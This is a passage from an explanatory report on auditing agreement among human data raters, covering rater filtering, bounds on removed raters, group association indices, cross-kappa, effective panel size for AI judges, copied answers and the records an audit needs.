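### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the final verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the variance of each rater's scores within a theme with the variance in random sets of that rater's scores. If the ratio of these two variances was near 1, the rater's scores varied as much within themes as across the whole dataset. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. According to the paper, removing inconsistent raters reversed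 the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests.

The appendix suggests a smaller effect. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or about 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11, which may overlap with the 17. Adding the two counts gives 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine both comparisons. They had also chosen many borderline requests, with 64% from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, and verdicts on such requests change easily.

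A bigger problem is that the ratio does not measure whether raters contradict themselves. PluriHarms contains mild and severe requests on related subjects. A careful rater who scores a safety question about self-harm 10 and a dangerous one 95 has a high variance within that theme. Someone who scores every request about self-harm 95 has no variance and looks perfectly consistent. Removing the "inconsistent" half may therefore remove people who judge by severity instead of subject. A more informative test would remove raters who give different scores when shown the same request again, and compare the result with removing the same number of raters at random.

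### Repeated and reworded items in practice

Repeats are cheap if a project plans for them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to rank careful raters, since a measured consistency of 80% on 20 items has a margin of error of about 18 points.

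For important datasets, they also suggest adding reworded versions of 10% to 15% of the items. The project can give the two versions to different raters to see whether the wording changes the average rating, or to the same rater some days apart to see whether individual answers stay the same. Someone should check beforehand that the two versions mean the same thing. For example, "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" differ in meaning because the second adds a requirement.

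A rater who follows a detailed rule will repeat her answers, so stable answers are not necessarily genuine. Repeating items also can't show that a rater consistently misreads a criterion. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may give every repeated item the same score as before. Interviewing a few raters about how they chose their scores would reveal the difference.

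## Detecting it in data already collected

Experiments need new ratings, but most projects that report an agreement coefficient have already finished collecting theirs. An auditor can still look for artificial agreement if the project kept its *disaggregated labels*, the individual ratings with rater identifiers from before any vote or filter. The audit can find signs of it but can rarely prove the cause, because nobody assigned the conditions at random.

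### Filters and cutoffs

The auditor can start by repeating the project's filtering one step at a time, recalculating agreement and the majority answers after each step. NVIDIA's researchers did this for agreement on the HelpSteer2 preferences. The auditor can then vary the cutoffs. If a project removed everyone who matched other raters less than 80% of the time, the auditor can repeat the calculations with cutoffs of 70%, 75% and 85%.

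In the earlier pool, a fifth of the items are contested, and majority raters match a typical colleague on about 86% of all items, while minority raters do so on about 79%. With a cutoff of 78%, both groups stay and two raters agree on 56% of the contested items. With a cutoff of 80%, the minority is removed and agreement on those items jumps to about 90%. A jump like this suggests that the cutoff removed a group of people who answer alike. Careless raters differ in how careless they are, so removing them would usually raise agreement more gradually as the cutoff rises. But raters who all misread the same rule would also answer alike, so the auditor has to look at the removed raters' answers before deciding that they were dissenters.

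In *VEATIC*, Ren, Ortega and colleagues (2023) had 192 people track the emotions of characters in 124 video clips, and compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. Leaving the person out of the average avoids the overlap that weakened the video-labelling study by Gutiérrez and colleagues. Only one person's correlation with the others was below 0.2, the cutoff for removal, and the researchers kept that person's ratings in case they reflected a valid alternative view. They did not report how many people a cutoff of 0.4 would have removed.

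### Raters who are missing from the data

If the project kept the ratings from raters it removed, the auditor can check whether those raters agreed with one another. People who click at random agree only as often as expected by chance. If the removed raters agree more often than that, they may share an opinion, or they may have used the same chatbot.

If the removed raters' ratings are gone but the project recorded how many raters it removed, the auditor can still calculate the largest effect the removal could have had. Suppose 80 of 100 raters remain, and 95% of them, or 76 people, call a comment harmful. The share in the full pool would be 76% if all 20 removed raters had called it harmless, and 96% if they had all called it harmful. The chance that two randomly chosen raters agree is about 90% among those who remain, but could be anywhere from 64% to 92% in the full pool.

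The range of possible values for the original share is always as wide as the proportion of raters removed. When a project removes half of its ratings, as HelpSteer2 did, a share of 95% among the remaining ratings could have been anywhere from about 48% to 98% among the original ones.

The range can be narrow enough to be useful. DICES-350 is a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. 123 people rated all 350 conversations, and the dataset's creators judged 19 of these raters unreliable. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) analysed the other 104 raters in *GRASP*. If at least 62 of the 104 called a conversation unsafe, they are a majority of the original 123 even if all 19 removed raters disagreed. If 42 or fewer did, there would be no majority even if all 19 had called it unsafe. The removed raters could therefore change the verdict only on conversations that 43 to 61 of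 the 104 called unsafe, and an auditor can count those.

A wide range shows that the result depends heavily on the removed raters, but not that they were dissenters. The auditor can narrow it with an assumption. If at least half of the 20 missing raters would have called the comment harmful, for example, the lower limit rises from 76% to 86%. The auditor cannot calculate a range for applicants who failed an entry test if the project did not record how many there were.

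### Agreement within and between groups

If agreement depends on who the raters are, people within a group should agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. Prabhakaran and colleagues measure this with a *group association index*:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

They mainly use Krippendorff's alpha for agreement within the group and a similar coefficient for pairs with one rater inside the group and one outside it. An index of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. To test whether a higher or lower value could be due to chance, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculate the index each time. Each rater's answers stay together, so the test accounts for some raters being strict on every item.

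The table shows some of the results for DICES-350.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect, but combining gender with race revealed differences. These results are tentative. Prabhakaran and colleagues examined 20 groups and found a significantly high or low index in six, while chance alone would produce about two. After a correction for the number of tests, only the result for White men remained significant, and the pool included only nine of them.

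They attribute the cohesion of these nine men to their preference for "safe", by nearly three to one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because alpha corrects for an overall preference. The men must also have chosen "unsafe" for some of the same conversations.

In a second dataset, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. Most world regions had an index significantly above 1; it was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America. A project that recruited in only one of these regions would have measured higher agreement than one that recruited in all of them.

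Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, compare separate rounds of labelling in which different people judged the same items. Their *cross-kappa* uses only pairs of ratings with one rater from each round:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For categories, observed disagreement is how often the two ratings of the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how often they differ when the two ratings can come from any items. Cross-kappa is low if the two rounds see things differently, but also if raters within each round hardly agree with one another. To separate these possibilities, Wong and colleagues divide it by the agreement within the rounds:

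normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa in round A × kappa in round B)

They tested this on four million judgements of facial expressions by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, who all watched the same videos and used the same platform and form.

| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
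| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in Mexico City and Budapest agreed about sadness almost as well with each other as among themselves. They rarely agreed about awe, but after accounting for this, the two cities' ratings were still fairly similar. Contentment is the important case for an auditor because raters in Mexico City and in Kuala Lumpur each agreed reasonably well among themselves, but there was no agreement between the cities, much like the experts and crowd workers in Narayanan's reanalysis. The raters may have seen different things in the faces or understood the word differently.

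Normalised cross-kappa also helps when the group association index rises only because a group is more careful. Suppose all raters see the items in the same way, but careful raters make fewer slips. Kappa is 0.25 between two careful raters, 0.16 between two less careful raters, and 0.20 between one of each. The careful group's index is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the group has a distinct perspective. Normalised cross-kappa is 0.20 / √(0.25 × 0.16) = 1, which correctly shows that the two groups see the items in the same way.

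Neither measure can detect an influence that all the groups share. If the form had led raters in every city towards the same answer, agreement would be high within and between cities.

Wong and colleagues also suggest having trusted raters relabel a random sample of a dataset, with at least two ratings per item. If the original raters agreed with one another far more than the trusted raters do, the original raters may have colluded or followed guidelines that oversimplified the task. But trusted raters may also agree less because they notice complications that others miss.

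### The effective number of raters

An auditor can also ask how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If the errors of any two of *n* raters have a correlation of *r*, their average is as precise as the average of this many raters with independent errors:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten raters with *r* = 0.5 therefore count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more raters hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here. Kohli used this formula to show that nine AI judges counted as about 2.2 votes. Panels of five already counted as 1.96 on average, and no number of similar judges would count as more than about 2.6.

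The formula uses the correlation between raters' errors, not between their ratings, since ratings also correlate when people recognise the same truth. In the variance model, a rating's error is everything in it except *s*, what independent people see. Raters share only the part of the error that comes from the design, so the correlation between their errors is *d* / (*d* + *u* + *e*). This is 4/7 under the strict rules, making ten raters count as about 1.6, and 0 with the clear-cut items, where all ten count. The correlation between two raters' ratings was 0.625 in both cases, so using it in the formula would make ten raters count as about 1.5 in each.

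To calculate errors, the auditor needs answers from outside the pool, such as checked answers or labels from other people. On contested items, comparing raters with these answers makes a shared opinion look like a shared error. Raters can also make the same mistakes because some items are hard, as when a blurred photograph misleads two people who have never met or seen the same guidelines.

To test whether difficulty explained the AI judges' shared errors, Kohli sorted the items into three levels by how much the hundred human raters disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors among items of the same level 10,000 times. This preserved each judge's error rate at each level but removed any other connection between the judges. The average correlation between errors was 0.39 in the real data and only 0.06 after shuffling, so difficulty as measured by these levels explains little of the correlation.

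If the judges had made independent errors at the same rates, their majority would have been right on about 94% of items, but it was right on only 72%. Sorting items into three levels of difficulty explained about 7% of this gap, and sorting them into ten explained 13.5%. On another dataset, ten levels explained about a third of the gap. Difficulty was measured by human disagreement, which may poorly reflect what makes an item hard for AI.

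Hossain and colleagues also apply the formula to unanimous verdicts, and estimate that ten small AI judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones even when all ten agree. This warning is useful but rough, because the formula describes the precision of an average over many items and does not give the chance that a particular unanimous verdict is right.

### Agreement on hard items and copied answers

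People who judge independently usually disagree more about hard items than easy ones. If agreement is as high on hard items as on easy ones, something other than the items may be determining the answers. The auditor needs a measure of difficulty from outside the ratings, because otherwise any item the raters agree on will look easy. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, earlier raters had split two to one on every post, yet the group with detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time. An auditor who knew about the earlier split could have guessed that the guidelines were determining the answers. But experts who can settle cases that confuse other people could produce the same result, so the auditor should check what training the raters had.

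Shared mistakes can reveal copying. Suppose two raters each get 10% of five-option questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong options, they will give the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.25% of questions, or one in 400. If they share 20 wrong answers in 400 questions, one may have copied the other, or both may have used the same source. An unclear rule or a tempting wrong option could also cause this, but then many other raters should make the same mistakes. If only these two do, copying or a shared source is more likely.

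Similar answers can also come from help that the project allowed. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep specialists marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings, with and without AI assistance. The assistance made their results more alike and more accurate when judged by a clinical standard. The researchers had trained the AI on that same standard, so the higher scores show that the specialists moved closer to it, not that it is right. An auditor who noticed only the similarity might have suspected copying.

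### When unanimity should lower confidence

An auditor can compare the number of items on which all raters agree with the number expected from independent raters. All nine of Kohli's judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same overall error rates would all be right on about 29.

That comparison exaggerates the problem because some items are easier than others. Suppose nine independent raters are each right 95% of the time on half the items and 60% of the time on the other half. Their overall accuracy is 77.5%, so if all items were equally difficult, all nine would be right on about 10% of them. Instead, all nine will be right on about 32%, because they will all be right on about 63% of the easy half. The auditor therefore has to compare items of similar difficulty, as Kohli did by shuffling errors within difficulty levels.

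Sometimes unanimity should make people less confident in an answer. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out a culprit from a line of people. In a fair parade, a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13%. But a few parades are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and in those each witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If half of all suspects are guilty and every witness picks the suspect, the chance of guilt is as follows.

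| Witnesses, all choosing the suspect | No biased parades | 1 parade in 10,000 biased | 1 parade in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 97.7% | 59% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 54% | 50% |

The first few identifications are good evidence of guilt. But witnesses at a fair identity parade often fail to recognise even a guilty suspect, so ten identifications in a row are very unlikely. They are much more likely at a biased parade, where they are not evidence of guilt. If one parade in 100 is biased, the chance of guilt peaks at 94% after three identifications, then falls towards 50%. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in ancient Jewish law that a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him.

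A suggested answer, a copied answer or a rule that settles the question regardless of what raters think can produce agreement among raters, as a biased identity parade does among witnesses. Suppose earlier research shows that people split about 60 to 40 on each of 100 comments. Five independent raters would be unanimous on only about nine of them (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.088). If they are unanimous on 60, the auditor should look for a shared influence. That influence may be harmless. For example, the new raters may have seen the surrounding conversation, which made the meaning clear, while the earlier raters saw only the comments.

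The same suspicion would be wrong for clear items. If raters recognise an obvious insult 95% of the time and a faulty process produces the answer "insult" 90% of the time, a long run of "insult" answers is more likely when the process works. Confidence then keeps rising with each rater who agrees. Gunn and colleagues' result also assumes that a biased parade affects all the witnesses and makes their answers completely uninformative. If biased witnesses still identified guilty suspects slightly more often than innocent ones, then as more witnesses agreed, the chance of guilt would fall at first and later rise again.

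### Comparing raters' reasons

Some projects ask raters to explain their answers, which lets an auditor check whether people who chose the same label had similar reasons. In the study by Ruggeri and colleagues, two raters often gave the same label under different rules.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used such explanations to study disagreement. They reanalysed HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that supported their answer. The researchers selected posts that some workers labelled "hate speech" and the rest labelled "offensive". For each pair of workers, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted.

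The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs of workers who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.77). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the workers mostly noticed the same content but had different thresholds for calling it hateful, which carelessness would not easily explain.

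This is reasonable evidence that the dissenting workers had read the posts. They could still have made mistakes, because someone who highlights the right words can click the wrong label or misunderstand the definition of hate speech. Highlights also show which words mattered to a worker, but not why. If a short post contains a single slur, nearly everyone will highlight it, whatever their reasoning. With only three workers per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers could not tell whether the thresholds reflected culture or personal habit.

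The lower figure is more interesting to an auditor of agreement. On these posts, workers who agreed on a label did not point to more similar evidence than workers who disagreed, so a project could not assume that two workers who chose the same label had the same reason. Different highlights do not prove that the agreement was artificial, though, since a post can contain several insults that each justify the label.

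It can also be a warning if many raters explain their answers in almost the same words, because they may have copied their explanations from one another or from a chatbot. They may also just be repeating the guidelines, which is the intended result if their task was to apply a policy.

### Records an audit needs

Most of these checks depend on records that a project has to keep while it is collecting ratings.

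| Record | How an auditor would use it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the guidelines, with dates | Compare ratings from before and after a rule changed |
| Gold questions, their answers and the pass mark | Check whether contested items decided who could stay |
| Removed raters, ratings and items, with reasons | Recalculate agreement, or limit the possible effect of what is missing |
| Rules for pay, rejection and suspension | Find out whether dissent cost raters money |
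| An identifier for each rater | Compare groups and look for shared mistakes |
| Raw labels, with times and any suggestions shown | Repeat the project's own calculations |

Few papers provide all of this. *Who Annotates in NLP?* examined 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers stated how raters were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks and gave the number of items for 86.0%. They provided guidelines complete enough for someone else to repeat the task for only 34.1%, and mentioned training for 18.7%. These figures may be too high for the whole field, because the researchers selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation. An AI model extracted the information, and its answers about guidelines agreed only moderately with the researchers' own (alpha 0.43).

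Filters are particularly hard to trace. Pairs of people who independently read a sample of the papers barely agreed on whether a paper had reported filtering ratings after collection (alpha = 0.19). The papers may have been vague, or the question may have been too broad, since it covered any quality control after collection. The assessment did not count how many papers disclosed gold answers, rater identifiers or raw labels, so it does not show how many datasets an outsider could audit.

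Documentation templates can prompt projects to record more. The one best suited to an audit is CrowdWorkSheets, a list of questions introduced by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022). Its questions cover the exact instructions, what raters earned, whether the project screened out any perspectives, how individual answers relate to the final labels, and whether raters can later withdraw their data. None of them specifically covers earlier versions of the guidelines, gold answers or the number of ratings removed.

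Honest answers to these questions can also reveal that a project selected raters by their opinions. In Díaz and colleagues' worked example, an imaginary project picks several tweets that its staff consider unambiguously toxic and rejects every rater who disagrees. Rejecting them would raise agreement about what is toxic, but a reader of the completed form would know that the project had done so.

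Asking for disclosure may not be enough. In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist for authors that covers annotation. *Who Annotates in NLP?* found that reporting was already improving before then. It found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain after the checklist was introduced, and later improvement was slower. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show that the checklist had no effect.

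Projects also have good reasons not to publish everything. Raw labels can reveal a rater's political or religious views, and removing names may not hide who the rater is. The DICES-350 pool included only four multiracial women, so adding their ages could identify one of them. In the example by Díaz and colleagues, the project prevents anyone from linking raters' answers to their demographic details. This protects the raters but prevents outsiders from comparing agreement within and between groups. A compromise is to publish random identifiers with broad categories and share more detail with researchers only under a confidentiality agreement.

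Publishing entry requirements can also make recruitment harder. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) warn in *SCOOTER* that people may misrepresent themselves to qualify if they know whom a study is looking for. Published gold answers would let raters pass the test without doing the work. A project can avoid most of these problems by releasing both after it finishes collecting ratings, though it will need new gold questions for its next dataset.

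Storing the records costs little, but preparing them for outsiders takes time. Checking by hand what papers disclose is expensive. *Who Annotates in NLP?* estimates that 41 papers took about €6,300 of staff time, or roughly €150 each, while the AI model processed the other 1,603 for about €5 each. Neither method can recover records that a project never kept, so a developer that wants an auditable dataset has to require these records in its contract with the vendor before the first rater starts work.
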